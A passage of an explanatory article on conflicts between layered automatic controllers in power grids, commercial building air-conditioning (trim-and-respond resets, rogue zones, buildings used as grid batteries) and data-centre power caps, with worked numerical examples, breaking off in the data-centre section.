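# Conflicting objectives between layers of automatic control, in power grids, buildings and AI agent teams

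## How layered controllers work and how their aims come apart

Power grids, buildings and data centres depend on automatic controllers, which engineers mostly arrange in layers. A controller is a device or program that measures something, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. An upper layer sets targets, limits or prices, and a lower layer acts under them. For example, a grid operator's computer sends a power station its output target, and a governor on the turbine moves the steam valve. This arrangement is old and usually works, but it can fail even when every controller does what its designer intended, because a target that makes sense for one layer may make no sense for the next.

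Engineers have found conflicts between control layers in the heating and cooling of buildings, in data centres, in voltage control on local power lines, in automated responses to electricity prices, and in batteries that follow a signal from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. They have also found them in Great Britain's local networks, in equipment that disconnects to protect itself, and in markets that pay for changes in generation or demand. Software developers now build teams of AI agents with a similar structure, in which a manager program assigns work to worker programs. The engineering cases can only suggest where to look for similar failures in these teams, and experiments on agents are needed to show whether they occur.

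### A single feedback loop

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses a furnace and a thermostat to explain the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures the room temperature. The thermostat compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the target temperature, and the difference between the two is the error. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which is the actuator, the device a controller operates. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out. The temperature climbs slightly past the setpoint, the thermostat switches the furnace off, and the room cools until the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the controller's action changes the measurement, and the measurement changes the controller's next action.

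A household thermostat is either on or off, but many other controllers respond in proportion to the error. Their gain is how strongly they react to a given error. The same chapter uses a car's cruise control as an example. In its simplified car, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope subtracts 5. Without feedback, the throttle stays fixed at the setting for 65 mph, and the car slows to 60 on that slope. If a controller instead opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph of error, the slope slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. Even on the flat, though, the car settles about 0.6 mph short of 65, because a proportional controller holds the throttle open only when there is some error.

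The usual fix is integral control, which keeps adjusting the output while any error remains, so the output settles only when the error is zero. Raising the gain also shrinks the error, but too high a gain makes the loop overcorrect, with each correction larger than the last. This is why a public-address system squeals when someone turns it up too far.

### The layers of a grid and of a building

Controllers on an alternating-current grid try to hold the frequency steady at 50 or 60 cycles a second. The frequency is tied to the speed of the spinning generators, which slow down when demand exceeds generation. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sorts the response by timescale in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021).

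The spinning mass of the machines releases energy immediately. Governors on individual generators then increase power output over roughly 10 to 60 seconds. This is primary control, and it stops the fall in frequency without restoring it, for the same reason that the car settled short of 65. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026) derive the remaining frequency error in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*. It equals the power shortfall divided by the combined gains and natural damping of everything that responds, so a larger gain shrinks the error but no finite gain removes it.

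Secondary control removes it in one to ten minutes. Each balancing area, the territory in which one operator keeps supply equal to demand, has a central controller that shifts the setpoints of selected generators until the frequency and the area's imports and exports are back on schedule. Tertiary control, the next layer up, looks for the cheapest mix of generators and rebuilds the reserves. NERC puts its timescale at ten minutes to hours. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) has the economic calculation running every 5 to 10 minutes, and *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) gives a timescale of quarter-hours.

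Grid engineers had to design one conflict out of this stack from early on. Suppose a power station fails in a neighbouring area and the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. In a healthy area whose governors respond with 50 MW per 0.1 Hz, 50 MW of extra power flows out to help. An area controller that looked only at the lines to its neighbours would register 50 MW of unscheduled exports and cut generation by 50 MW, cancelling the governors' help in the middle of an emergency. So operators add a frequency term, the bias, to the error that the area controller works on:

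area control error = excess exports + bias × frequency deviation = 50 MW + (500 MW/Hz × −0.1 Hz) = 0

When the error is zero, the area controller does not interfere with the governors' response. The bias is only an estimate of that response, and NERC, citing early research by Nathan Cohn, one of the developers of area control, says it is better to set the bias too high than too low. If the bias is too low, the error is positive and the controller withdraws part of the governors' help, whereas a bias that is too high makes the controller add a little more.

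Large buildings are also controlled in layers. A controller in each room moves a valve or an air damper to hold the temperature steady. An air handler, the fan unit that serves a floor or a wing, does the same for the temperature and pressure of the air it sends to those rooms. A central plant of chillers and boilers maintains the temperature of the water that the air handlers use. A supervisory program sets schedules and setpoints for all of these layers, often to limit the energy bill. Each layer relies on the one above for its supply, so a damper can open all the way and still fail to cool the room if the air handler is sending out warm air.

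### Why engineers use layers at all

A single computer that measured and decided everything would have no layers with conflicting aims, but speed is the first obstacle to building one. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) uses an aircraft as an example. The part that keeps the aircraft stable has to react very quickly, so its calculations must be simple, while the part that plans the route has to look far ahead, so it runs slowly. The planning part sends a path to the stabilizing part and receives the tracking error, which is how far the aircraft is from that path. Neither part could do the other's job in the time available.

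Central control is also difficult because it requires collecting the state of every component. Wu, van Schuppen and Lin (2026), in *Control and Stability of a Multilevel Power System*, judge that central schemes scale badly and are fragile. They instead design a local grid with six levels, from single buildings through streets and towns up to a region of three million people. Each level reports its predicted demand upward about every five minutes and otherwise acts on its own measurements. They also derive bounds on how much performance this design loses compared with central control.

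Layers can also have different aims because they belong to different people or organisations, and better computers would not change that. Different organisations run neighbouring balancing areas in a power grid. They trade under agreements, and none of them can simply take over another's generators. A tenant, a landlord and a grid operator have much the same relationship.

Nobody designed the grid's layers to a single plan. Dall'Anese and colleagues describe the hierarchy as "organically grown". *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* observes that most of the literature examines each timescale separately, without studying how they interact.

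### The problem stated formally

Let *x* be what the upper layer chooses (a setpoint, a limit or a price) and *y* be what the lower layer does. The upper layer's objective is to minimise a function *F(x, y)*. The lower layer takes *x* as given and responds with *y\*(x)*, the *y* that minimises its own function *f(x, y)*. Because the upper layer controls *y* only through *x*, it has to minimise *F(x, y\*(x))*. The two layers are consistent when the lower layer's response also serves the upper layer's objective. In the strictest version, *y\*(x)* is the *y* the upper layer would choose if it controlled *y* directly.

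Layers with inconsistent objectives can still work together if the upper layer can predict the lower layer's response and has enough range in its requests to get the result it needs. Suppose a network operator needs a factory to draw 3 MW, so it minimises *F* = (*y* − 3)², where *y* is the factory's draw. The factory's production plan calls for 5 MW, and its contract penalises any departure from the operator's request *x*, so the factory minimises *f* = (*y* − *x*)² + (*y* − 5)². Setting the derivative of *f* to zero gives *y\** = (*x* + 5)/2. If the operator requests 3 MW, the factory draws 4 MW. To get 3 MW, the operator has to request 1 MW, which it can do if it knows *f* and the contract allows so low a request. If the contract forbids requests below 2 MW, the closest the operator can get is 3.5 MW.

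Mihajlo Mesarović, D. Macko and Y. Takahara set out a general theory of such arrangements in *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems* (1970). They had previewed it while at Case Western Reserve University, in a paper for IFAC's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969), the proceedings of an international congress on automatic control. In that paper they complained that engineers were building multilevel systems "without any theoretical support".

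Their scheme has three kinds of problem, one more than the formulation above. Each lower unit has its own problem, the upper unit has another, and the overall problem is the one the whole system is meant to solve. They expected the lower units' objectives to conflict with the overall one. The upper unit's task, which they called coordination, was to adjust the lower problems so that when each lower unit solves its own, the overall problem is solved too. *Coordinability of dynamic systems* (Takahara and Mesarovic, 1969) defines coordination more briefly as the decision problem of a control unit embedded in a hierarchy.

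They proposed two ways for the upper unit to coordinate the lower ones. It can give each lower unit a forecast of what its neighbours will send, and correct the forecast until it matches what they do send. Or it can change the objective functions that the lower units minimise until the inputs each unit requires from the others match the inputs it receives. The second method is closely related to coordination by price.

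The third problem is that *F*, the upper layer's objective, may be a poor stand-in for the overall objective. Having the upper unit solve the overall problem in full would avoid that risk, but then, according to the 1969 paper, the lower units would merely pass on orders and the hierarchy would have no purpose. The designer has to find an upper problem that is much simpler than the overall problem but whose solution still solves it.

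### Three failures

Counteraction is one controller undoing the effect of another's action. The area controller without a bias term would do this to the governors. Counteraction can be hard to notice because the monitored quantity may stay steady while two actuators work against each other.

Controllers start to oscillate when they respond too strongly or too late to one another's corrections. Each correction then creates a new error for another controller to correct. Engineers call this "hunting" when it never settles.

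Exploitation occurs when a lower layer raises its own score or pay under the upper layer's rule without serving the rule's purpose. The factory above could do this by lying. If it declares that its plan needs only 3 MW, the operator requests 3, the factory draws 4, and the factory's cost is 2, compared with 8 if it had told the truth. In a story retold in the feedback textbook, a new worker at a nitroglycerin plant had orders to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, and the supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Unlike counteraction and oscillation, which can occur without cleverness anywhere in the system, exploitation needs a lower layer with some freedom in how it meets the rule, usually because a person, a company or an optimising program is making the choices.

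### Two setpoints in one room

Counteraction is simple enough to work out by hand. Put two integral controllers in one room, A with a setpoint of 21 °C and B with a setpoint of 22 °C, both with a gain of 0.5. Each can heat (positive output) or cool (negative output), and one unit of output moves the room by one degree. With both off, the room sits at 20 °C, so its temperature is *T* = 20 + *a* + *b*. At every step the controllers update their outputs:

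new *a* = *a* + 0.5 × (21 − *T*)

new *b* = *b* + 0.5 × (22 − *T*)

The two lines add up to a change in total output of 21.5 − *T*. Since the room temperature follows the total output, the new temperature is *T* + (21.5 − *T*) = 21.5, whatever it was before. At 21.5, controller A has an error of −0.5 and lowers its output by 0.25, while B has an error of +0.5 and raises its output by 0.25. The same thing happens at every later step.

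| Step | Room (°C) | Output of A (setpoint 21) | Output of B (setpoint 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 21.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 21.5 | −3.00 | 4.50 |

Subtracting the first line from the second shows why feedback cannot stop this. *T* cancels out, so the gap *b* − *a* grows by 0.5 × (22 − 21) = 0.5 at every step, whatever the room temperature. If the gains were unequal, the room would settle nearer the setpoint of the controller with the higher gain, but the outputs would still drift apart, and a larger difference between the setpoints would make them drift faster.

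The conflict ends only when the equipment reaches a limit. If A can cool by at most 3 units, it reaches that limit at step 15. After that, only B can still adjust its output, and it brings the room to 22 °C with 5 units of heating against A's 3 units of cooling. Without A's cooling, 2 units of heating would have been enough. If B's heater had reached its limit first, at 3 units, A would have brought the room to 21 °C with 2 units of cooling. The final temperature therefore depends on which machine has less headroom, the unused capacity left before a limit, rather than on anyone's decision about which setpoint is right.

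In *Split parallel control*, Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad (2025) simulated the same conflict with a more realistic process that includes a time delay. With setpoints of 50 and 52, the controlled value stayed at 51 while the two outputs moved apart. At about time 80, one output reached 0% and the value rose to 52.

Chemical plants use this arrangement on purpose. In the paper's household example, hot-water heating has a setpoint of 23 °C and more expensive electric heating has a setpoint of 22 °C. On a mild day, the drift pushes the electric heater to zero and the hot water holds the room at 23 °C. On a very cold day, the hot water reaches 100%, the temperature falls towards 22 °C, and the electric heater comes on. The instability is useful here because it switches off the more expensive heater without extra logic. Both devices can only heat, so the drift ends with one of them off, whereas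 in the room with A and B it ends with a cooler running at full power against a heater. In the household example, someone also chose in advance which heater should switch off.

### Clashes between controllers that share an aim

Many controllers clash even when, unlike A and B, they have the same setpoint. The textbook *PID Controllers* simulates two motors that turn the same shaft, with identical controllers and the same speed setpoint. After a brief error in the second motor's speed measurement, the first motor carries much more of the load and the second one brakes. The algebra from the room example explains why. With equal setpoints, the gap between the controllers' outputs no longer grows, but nothing reduces it, so it keeps whatever value the last disturbance left. The book's remedy is to send the output of a single integral controller to both motors, which doesn't require changing the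 setpoint.

When two controllers push the same quantity in the same direction, their gains add. Forsman and colleagues tuned two identical loops so that each was stable alone but would become unstable if its gain rose by about 31%. Running both in effect doubled the gain. With setpoints of 50 and 51, the simulated system never settled. With setpoints of 50 and 52, one output reached its limit and the oscillation died away. They advise tuning each loop to tolerate at least a doubling of its gain.

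Controllers can interfere with each other even when they regulate different quantities. *PID Controllers* gives an example, which it describes as somewhat extreme, of two loops that each behave well with a gain of 19 while the other is off, but are unstable when both are on. The gains have to be reduced to 2 and 0.8, which makes the response much slower. Grid operators also deliberately accept slower control. According to *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections*, every practical area controller has to be slow enough that it does not interact with the governors beneath it. In this arrangement, called timescale separation, one layer settles much faster than the other acts, so each can treat the other as nearly constant.

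A fair test for telling the two kinds of conflict apart is to imagine that the controllers have the same accurate measurements and well-matched speeds. If the trouble would persist, the aims conflict and somebody has to decide between them; otherwise, it came from timing or information. Applying the test takes some thought because the symptoms can be identical. For example, if A and B both have a setpoint of 21.5 °C, but A's sensor reads half a degree high and B's half a degree low, their errors are 21 − *T* and 22 − *T*, as before, and every number in the table is the same. An engineer looking at the logged outputs could not tell whether the controllers had different setpoints or badly calibrated sensors.

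## Buildings: room controllers, the central plant and the grid operator

Many offices, hospitals and university buildings use variable-air-volume cooling, in which a central fan sends air at one temperature through the ducts and the flow into each room varies. These systems served 30% of US commercial floor space in 2018, according to *Incomplete Air Mixing Reduces the Efficiency of Commercial Buildings* (Lin, de Chalendar and Mathieu, 2025). Room controllers maintain temperatures, while central controllers are often set up to save energy, and these aims can conflict. Researchers have also tried using such buildings like batteries for the power grid, which adds a third layer of control with its own aim.

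### Four loops in one building

*Round-trip efficiency of fast demand response in a large commercial air conditioner* (Beil, Hiskens and Backhaus, 2015) describes a typical air-conditioning system in a 30,000 m² office building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The room controllers move dampers, which are flaps that let in more or less cold air. When many dampers open, the pressure in the duct drops, and a second controller speeds up the fan to restore it. A third controller adjusts a chilled-water valve to hold the supply air at its set temperature, and a fourth switches compressors on and off to keep the chilled water at its own setpoint.

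The dampers and the fan respond in about a minute, and the two water loops in about ten. The supervisory program changes their setpoints more slowly. The dampers stay at least 20–30% open so that every room gets some fresh air, but this minimum causes a lot of problems.

### Heating and cooling at the same time

Suppose the supply air is at 13 °C and the rooms have a setpoint of 22 °C. A kilogram of air takes up about 1,000 joules for each degree it warms, so a minimum flow of 0.1 kg a second removes 900 watts of heat from a room. An empty meeting room might gain only 400 watts from its surroundings. Its damper is already at the minimum, so the room would get too cold unless a heating coil in the duct added 500 watts, cancelling that much of the chiller's cooling.

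An energy-saving program could raise the supply air to 17 °C. The minimum flow would then remove 500 watts, and the coil would have to add only 100. But a sunny office down the corridor, which gains 2,000 watts, would need 0.40 kg of air a second instead of 0.22. If its damper can pass only 0.3, the office would overheat, and even with a bigger damper the fan would use more power. No single supply temperature is best for both rooms, so better sensors would not help, and somebody has to decide how to trade reheating against discomfort.

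In its handbook chapter *Design and Application of Controls*, ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, advises designers against heating and cooling at the same time, except to control humidity. Air cold enough to lose its moisture may be too cold to send into a room.

The same chapter warns against humidifying and dehumidifying at the same time. Two air conditioners in one computer room can do this even if their sensors are accurate and their setpoints are identical, because relative humidity depends on temperature. When servers warm air from 22 °C to 26 °C, its relative humidity falls from 50% to about 39%, though its water content stays the same. If both machines are set to 45%, the one drawing in the cooler air removes water and the one drawing in the warmer air adds it. Engineers can prevent this by giving both machines the same reading, or by controlling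 the dew point, which depends on the water in the air and not on its temperature.

### Trim and respond

The fan uses less power when the duct pressure is low, but a room whose damper is fully open can't get more air unless the pressure rises. The best pressure is therefore the lowest that still gives every room enough air, and it changes throughout the day with the sun and the number of people. ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a voluntary collection of control sequences first published in 2018, uses a method called trim and respond to find this pressure by trial. Trane, an equipment manufacturer, notes that the guideline also suggests this method for setting the temperatures of the supply air, chilled water and hot water.

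A room's controller sends a request when its damper is more than 95% open, and withdraws it when the damper falls below 85%. At fixed intervals the central controller counts the requests. If there are few, it trims the setpoint, which means moving it a small step in the energy-saving direction. If there are more than a set number, it responds with a larger step the other way. ASHRAE (2019) gives an example for duct pressure, measured in pascals (Pa), with a step every two minutes. With *R* as the number of requests and two requests ignored, the rule is:

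if *R* ≤ 2: change = −10 Pa

if *R* > 2: change = +15 × (*R* − 2) Pa, but never more than +37 Pa

The fan starts at 11:55 with a setpoint of 120 Pa, and the reset begins five minutes later.

| Time | Requests | Change (Pa) | New setpoint (Pa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | – | – | 120 |
| 12:02 | 1 | −10 | 110 |
| 12:04 | 2 | −10 | 100 |
| 12:06 | 3 | +15 | 115 |
| 12:08 | 4 | +30 | 145 |
| 12:10 | 6 | +37 (limit) | 182 |
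| 12:12 | 3 | +15 | 197 |
| 12:14 | 0 | −10 | 187 |

The original rule trimmed the setpoint at every step and added any response to that. If a designer chose equal amounts for the trim and the response, one request above the threshold left the setpoint unchanged, even though a room was short of air. ASHRAE removed this flaw in 2019 by making each step either a trim or a response.

Unlike the network operator in the factory example, the central controller here needs no model of the layer below. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a simulation study that uses the method as its baseline, points out that many local loops can share a fan this way without anyone solving an optimisation problem. But the setpoint hardly ever settles, because it drifts down until rooms run short of air, jumps up and drifts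 down again. ASHRAE treats a slow cycle as normal for a healthy loop, so this is a mild and deliberate form of hunting.

It can also get worse. Dampers like those at Los Alamos take about a minute to respond, and the central setpoint changes every two minutes, so the two timescales are close. Zhou reports in *Demonstration of Energy Saving and Control Performance of Tiered Trim and Respond* that many versions of the method are hard to implement because of unstable control, complicated tuning or lost comfort.

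### One bad room

A room with a stuck damper or a thermostat set far too low, which engineers call a rogue zone, sends requests all day. The rule in the example above ignores two rogue zones, but with a third it raises the pressure setpoint by 15 Pa every two minutes until the setpoint reaches its maximum and stays there. The fan then runs at high pressure for the whole building because of three rooms.

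Ignoring a set number of requests is the simplest remedy, but two rooms that are really short of air can then stay that way indefinitely. Choosing the number therefore means deciding in advance how much comfort the building gives up to save energy. ASHRAE used to give a fixed default, but a single value was wrong for many applications. In an addendum to the guideline, ASHRAE (2024) tells designers how to choose the number for each one.

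Designers can also give each room an importance multiplier, which scales its requests. A multiplier of zero cancels a room's requests, according to customer guidance from 75F, a controls company. A high multiplier protects an important room but also increases the effect of its faults. With a multiplier of 3, even one request caused by a stuck damper counts as three, which exceeds the two requests the system ignores. The guideline also has the system calculate the share of running hours each room spends sending requests and raise an alarm when that share is too high. ASHRAE (2024) has extended both tools to every kind of request, including those that switch on a hot-water plant.

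False requests can come from faulty control logic as well as broken equipment. ASHRAE (2024) also corrected a flaw in the guideline that could generate requests when no valve or control loop was above 95%.

Even after an alarm, a rogue zone can keep driving the setpoint until someone repairs it. *Safe Enough for the Cath Lab* (Casillas, House and colleagues, 2026) describes software that prevents this. A team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ENFRA, an energy services company, ran trim and respond in three medical facilities and used the software to discard requests from any zone that broke certain rules. One rule applies when a reheat valve is supposedly closed but the air leaving the reheat coil is at least 5 °F (2.8 °C) warmer than the air supplied to it. Such leaking valves were the most common fault, and they heat air that the plant has just cooled without any controller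 ordering it.

The system they studied most closely serves 146 zones of a hospital in Glendale, California, and resets the supply air temperature between 52 and 60 °F (11 and 16 °C). It lowers the temperature when zones send more than eight requests, raises it when they send fewer than six and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Three zones serve heart catheterisation laboratories, which have humidity limits. If the relative humidity in any of them exceeds 58.5%, that zone sends nine requests at once, enough to lower the supply temperature whatever the rest of the building needs. Early on 13 October 2025, this primacy rule lowered the supply air temperature for all 146 zones from about 58 °F to just under 55 °F.

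It was hard to tell a fault from a legitimate need. The software initially treated any cooling setpoint of 70 °F (21 °C) or below as a fault, and it flagged 51 of the 146 zones in the first weeks. Many were rooms the hospital deliberately kept near 68 °F. Discarding so many requests would probably have made the supply air too warm. The team lowered the threshold to 67 °F, and the number of flagged zones dropped to seven.

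A worse failure followed on 22 August 2025 at another air handler, which served more than 50 zones and used the pressure reset. The building lost power. The fan soon restarted, but the chillers stayed off for hours, so the rooms warmed up and every damper opened fully. The fan could not supply enough air for all the zones. One of the rules classed a zone as rogue if it got too little air, so the software began to discard requests from the zones that were short of air. With fewer requests, the pressure setpoint fell, more zones ran short and the software discarded their requests too. More than 30 zones had triggered the rule by the time staff intervened.

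The team removed that rule from all its sites, partly because of power cuts and partly because the software could treat the effect of its own action as a fault in the room. The reset is meant to lower the pressure, and low pressure can cause low airflow. Casillas and colleagues suggest capping how many zones the software may ignore at once, which would limit the damage from any rule that misfires in this way.

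The paper gives no figure for the energy saved. It reports that the old setpoint stayed at its 55 °F minimum for long periods, while the new one moves across its whole range, and the chilled-water valves close further when the setpoint is high. This makes a saving likely, although the hospital's humidity requests offset some of it.

Savings also depend heavily on tuning, so a single percentage for "Guideline 36" would mean little. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* compares two versions of the same sequences in a benchmark from November 2026, where lower scores are better. The basic version scored 0.01385 and the tuned one 0.01044, about a quarter lower. The tuned version keeps the basic control blocks and adds features such as holiday detection, learned start-up times and a lower night temperature in severe cold. *Building2Building* (2026), another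 benchmark, also uses trim and respond as a baseline for learned controllers. The choice of constants matters there too, because a badly tuned baseline makes the learned controllers look better by comparison.

### Using the building as a battery

A large building takes hours to warm up, so its fans can use less power for a while, and more later, without anyone noticing. A grid operator can therefore treat the building like a battery. Drawing more power than normal charges it by cooling the building below its usual temperature, and drawing less discharges it.

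A building could respond to the grid operator's request by slowing its fan, but its own controllers would counteract the change. The duct pressure would fall, and the pressure controller would speed the fan up again. If engineers disabled that controller, the rooms would warm up and their dampers would open. Researchers mostly avoid this conflict by changing all the thermostat setpoints together. Raising them closes the dampers, which raises the duct pressure and makes the fan slow down, so the room controllers help meet the grid's request. When the event ends and the setpoints return to normal, however, the same controllers use energy to remove any heat that has built up.

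On about 15 days, Beil and colleagues shifted nearly all of the roughly 500 thermostats in the Los Alamos building to raise fan power by a fixed amount, usually 30 kW, for 15 minutes and then lower it by the same amount for another 15. They also ran tests in the opposite order. The building had 90 minutes to recover between tests. The extra energy used in one half should have roughly equaled the energy saved in the other, but fan power often stayed above normal for about an hour afterwards.

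Round-trip efficiency is the energy saved below the baseline divided by the energy used above it, over the whole two hours. The baseline is an estimate of what the fans would have used without the test. A perfect battery would score 1. Across 83 tests the average was 0.46, and including the chillers reduced it to 0.42. The 37 tests that used more power in the first half averaged 0.61, and the 46 that used less in the first half averaged 0.34.

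An efficiency of 0.46 means that the building draws about 16.3 kWh for every 7.5 kWh it gives back to the grid. Beil and colleagues calculated that, at 10 cents per kWh, the lost energy would cost a building that helps balance the grid from minute to minute about $29 an hour for each megawatt offered. That was close to the usual marginal cost of this service in PJM's market, so the owner could expect little profit.

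### Does the loss come from the test?

Raman and Barooah (2018), in *On the round-trip efficiency of an HVAC-based virtual battery*, argued that the low figure was an artefact of testing one cycle at a time. They reasoned that the room temperature stays between fixed limits however often the fans speed up and slow down, because the outdoor air can only warm the building so far and the supply air can only cool it so far. The time needed to recover at the end therefore has a fixed upper limit too, while the energy exchanged with the grid grows with every cycle, without limit.

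Let *n* be the number of cycles, *t* the length of each half-cycle and *r* the recovery time at full extra power. Then

efficiency = *nt* / (*nt* + *r*)

which approaches 1 as *n* grows. With 15-minute halves, a single-cycle efficiency of 0.46 corresponds to a recovery of 17.6 minutes. If the recovery stayed that long, the efficiency would be 0.89 after ten cycles and 0.99 after a hundred.

The theorem is sound, but it shows only how repetition dilutes a loss at the end of a test, not that the loss at Los Alamos was of that kind. In the model, a single cycle that starts with more power always has an efficiency below 1, and one that starts with less power has an efficiency above 1 if each half lasts longer than about 12 minutes. The experiment found the lowest efficiencies when the power went down first, a mismatch that Raman and Barooah acknowledge. The model's efficiencies are also too high.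 For half-cycles of 15 minutes, it gives about 0.88 when the power goes up first and 1.01 when it goes down first, compared with the measured 0.61 and 0.34.

The perfect efficiency in the first paper came partly from cooling the occupants slightly less. In the model, a building that cycles for a long time ends up slightly warmer on average, by 0.11 °C in one example. *Analysis of Round-Trip Efficiency of an HVAC-Based Virtual Battery*, a follow-up by Raman and Barooah, required the average temperature to stay the same. This takes some extra cooling in every cycle, so the loss doesn't average out over many cycles, and the long-run efficiency fell to between 0.85 and 1. For the example with 0.11 °C of warming, their formula gives 0.89.

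MacDonald, Vrettos and Callaway (2020), in *A Critical Exploration of the Efficiency Impacts of Demand Response from HVAC*, compared the experiments with the simulations and instead blamed inaccurate control and biased baselines. The Los Alamos team had no feedback from fan power. It used a formula to convert the desired kilowatts into degrees and sent the result to the thermostats. If the fans deliver the full increase but only two-thirds of the decrease, the efficiency comes out at 0.67, even if the building itself wastes no energy. Repeating the test would not remove the error, because it recurs in every cycle.

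The minimum damper opening could explain these lopsided responses. Dampers already near their minimum cannot close much further when a test begins with a request for less power, but they have plenty of room to open in the second half. MacDonald and colleagues find some support for this in earlier tests at three University of Michigan buildings. In the tests that began with less power, the average efficiency was 1.08 when researchers moved the setpoints by 2 °F and 0.48 when they moved them by 4 °F. MacDonald and colleagues say that confirming the explanation would take a closer look at the buildings' internal data.

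The baseline matters because the result depends on small differences between large numbers. Beil and colleagues used a straight line between the fan power before and after each test. Commercial buildings tend to use more power than this in the middle of the day, which makes the extra consumption look larger than it is. Beil and colleagues checked their method on undisturbed days and estimated an error of around 10%, which is too small to explain a score of 0.46 on its own.

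The Michigan group and North Carolina State University then tried repeated cycles in real buildings. *Stay cool and be flexible* (Keskar, Lei and colleagues, 2020) reports results from eight campus buildings. Four of them illustrate how much the pattern varies between buildings. The figures are the average extra fan energy per test in kWh, and negative values mean a saving.

| Building | More power first, one cycle | More power first, two cycles | Less power first, one cycle | Less power first, two cycles |
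|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering II (N. Carolina) | −4.3 | 13 | 11 | 35 |
| Engineering III (N. Carolina) | −0.66 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Thayer (Michigan) | 0.72 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Dana (Michigan) | 3.0 | −1.3 | 5.0 | −0.44 |

If the whole loss came from one recovery at the end, a second cycle should have added little to it. In the two North Carolina buildings, the second cycle added a lot, but in the two Michigan buildings the loss shrank or became a saving. Two cycles are too few to test a theorem about the long run, but the North Carolina figures suggest that some buildings lose energy in each cycle.

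Keskar and colleagues also found that the reheat coils worked against the shift. When the thermostat setpoints went up to save fan power, the reheat valves opened, because rooms already at minimum airflow now needed heat to reach the higher setpoint. The building was adding heat while cutting its cooling, and a meter on the fans would record only the drop in fan power.

### Feedback from the fan

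Lin and colleagues suggest another cause, which a building's sensors cannot detect. Cold air may linger near the vent instead of mixing with the rest of the room, so some of it leaves before it has absorbed much heat, and the thermostat's reading doesn't represent the room. When they added a pocket of unmixed air to a standard building model, the simulated fan power followed the pattern in data from six real buildings more closely than before. They don't claim that poor mixing explains everything, and they think nobody could measure all the possible causes.

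The proposed controller works whatever the cause. It measures fan power, compares it with the power the grid operator requested and adjusts the thermostat setpoints to close the gap. After the event, it runs for another hour with a target of zero deviation, then returns the building to its normal settings. In simulation, this raised the efficiency from 0.75 to 0.99 for events that began with less power and lowered it from 1.14 to 0.91 for events that began with more. The original 1.14 came from leaving the building too warm afterwards, so the drop isn't a real loss. Room temperatures also stayed closer to normal in both cases.

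The new layer still depends on a good baseline. When the simulated forecast predicted a 3 °F rise in outdoor temperature that did not occur, the efficiency fell to 0.86 for events that began with more power and 0.93 for the others. Real forecasts must also account for people coming and going, which the simulation left out.

Even a perfectly controlled building has to keep some headroom for the grid. MacDonald and colleagues describe an experiment in two identical test rooms at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where following a fast grid signal increased energy use by only 1–2%. But the fan had to run at a less economical speed so that it could both speed up and slow down, which used 68% more fan electricity than running the room for the lowest energy use.

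Trim and respond is designed to remove that headroom by lowering the pressure until the dampers in the rooms that need the most air are almost fully open. If a grid signal then lowered every thermostat setpoint to draw more power, many dampers would open past 95% at the same time and send requests for more pressure. Under ASHRAE's example settings, the pressure setpoint could rise by 37 Pa every two minutes, or 259 Pa over a 15-minute event, and fan power would probably overshoot the requested increase. Lin and colleagues saw no pressure resets during their field tests, and they note that few buildings have adopted Guideline 36. They leave the combination of pressure resets and grid signals to future research.

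## Data centres: power caps, efficiency controllers and workload placement

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that run websites, company databases and AI models. Its operator wants a low electricity bill and must keep every circuit and cooling unit within its capacity. Slowing a server's processor helps with both, so several control programs may adjust the same processor. This was less of a problem in the buildings in the previous section, because most dampers, fans and valves had their own controller.

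*No "Power" Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) examines five kinds of power controller that were already on the market. It describes how they would interfere with one another if an operator installed them all, and presents a design in which they work together.

### Five controllers

| Controller | Aim | What it adjusts | Interval (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency controller | Use no more power than a server's current work needs | Processor speed | 1 |
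| Server cap | Keep one server within its power budget | Processor speed | 5 |
| Enclosure cap | Keep a chassis of 20 servers within its budget | Processor speeds across the chassis | 25 |
| Group cap | Keep a rack or the whole data centre within its budget | Processor speeds across the group | 50 |
| Placement controller | Run all the work on as few servers as possible | Which server runs each virtual machine | 500 |

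A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, and the placement controller can move it between servers. Once a server is empty, the controller switches it off.

The efficiency controller measures utilisation, the share of the processor's capacity in use, and normally holds it at 75%. If a server is only 10% busy, the controller slows the processor, which saves power and raises utilisation. The three power caps guard against overheating. Heat takes time to build up, so power use can briefly exceed the budget.

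### Two controllers, one processor speed

The efficiency controller and the server cap conflict because both set the processor's speed. The efficiency controller uses this rule, where "work" is the capacity in use, in megahertz:

new speed = speed − 0.8 × (work ÷ target) × (target − utilisation)

Suppose a server's work needs 600 MHz. The efficiency controller settles at 800 MHz, where utilisation is 75%, but the power budget allows only 700 MHz, so the server cap cuts the speed to that level. The same work now keeps the processor busier, so the efficiency controller raises the speed again. The speeds in the table can take any value, although real processors offer only a few fixed speeds.

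| Time units since the cut | Speed (MHz) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 86% |
| 1 | 769 | 78% |
| 2 | 788 | 76% |
| 3 | 795 | 75% |
| 4 | 798 | 75% |

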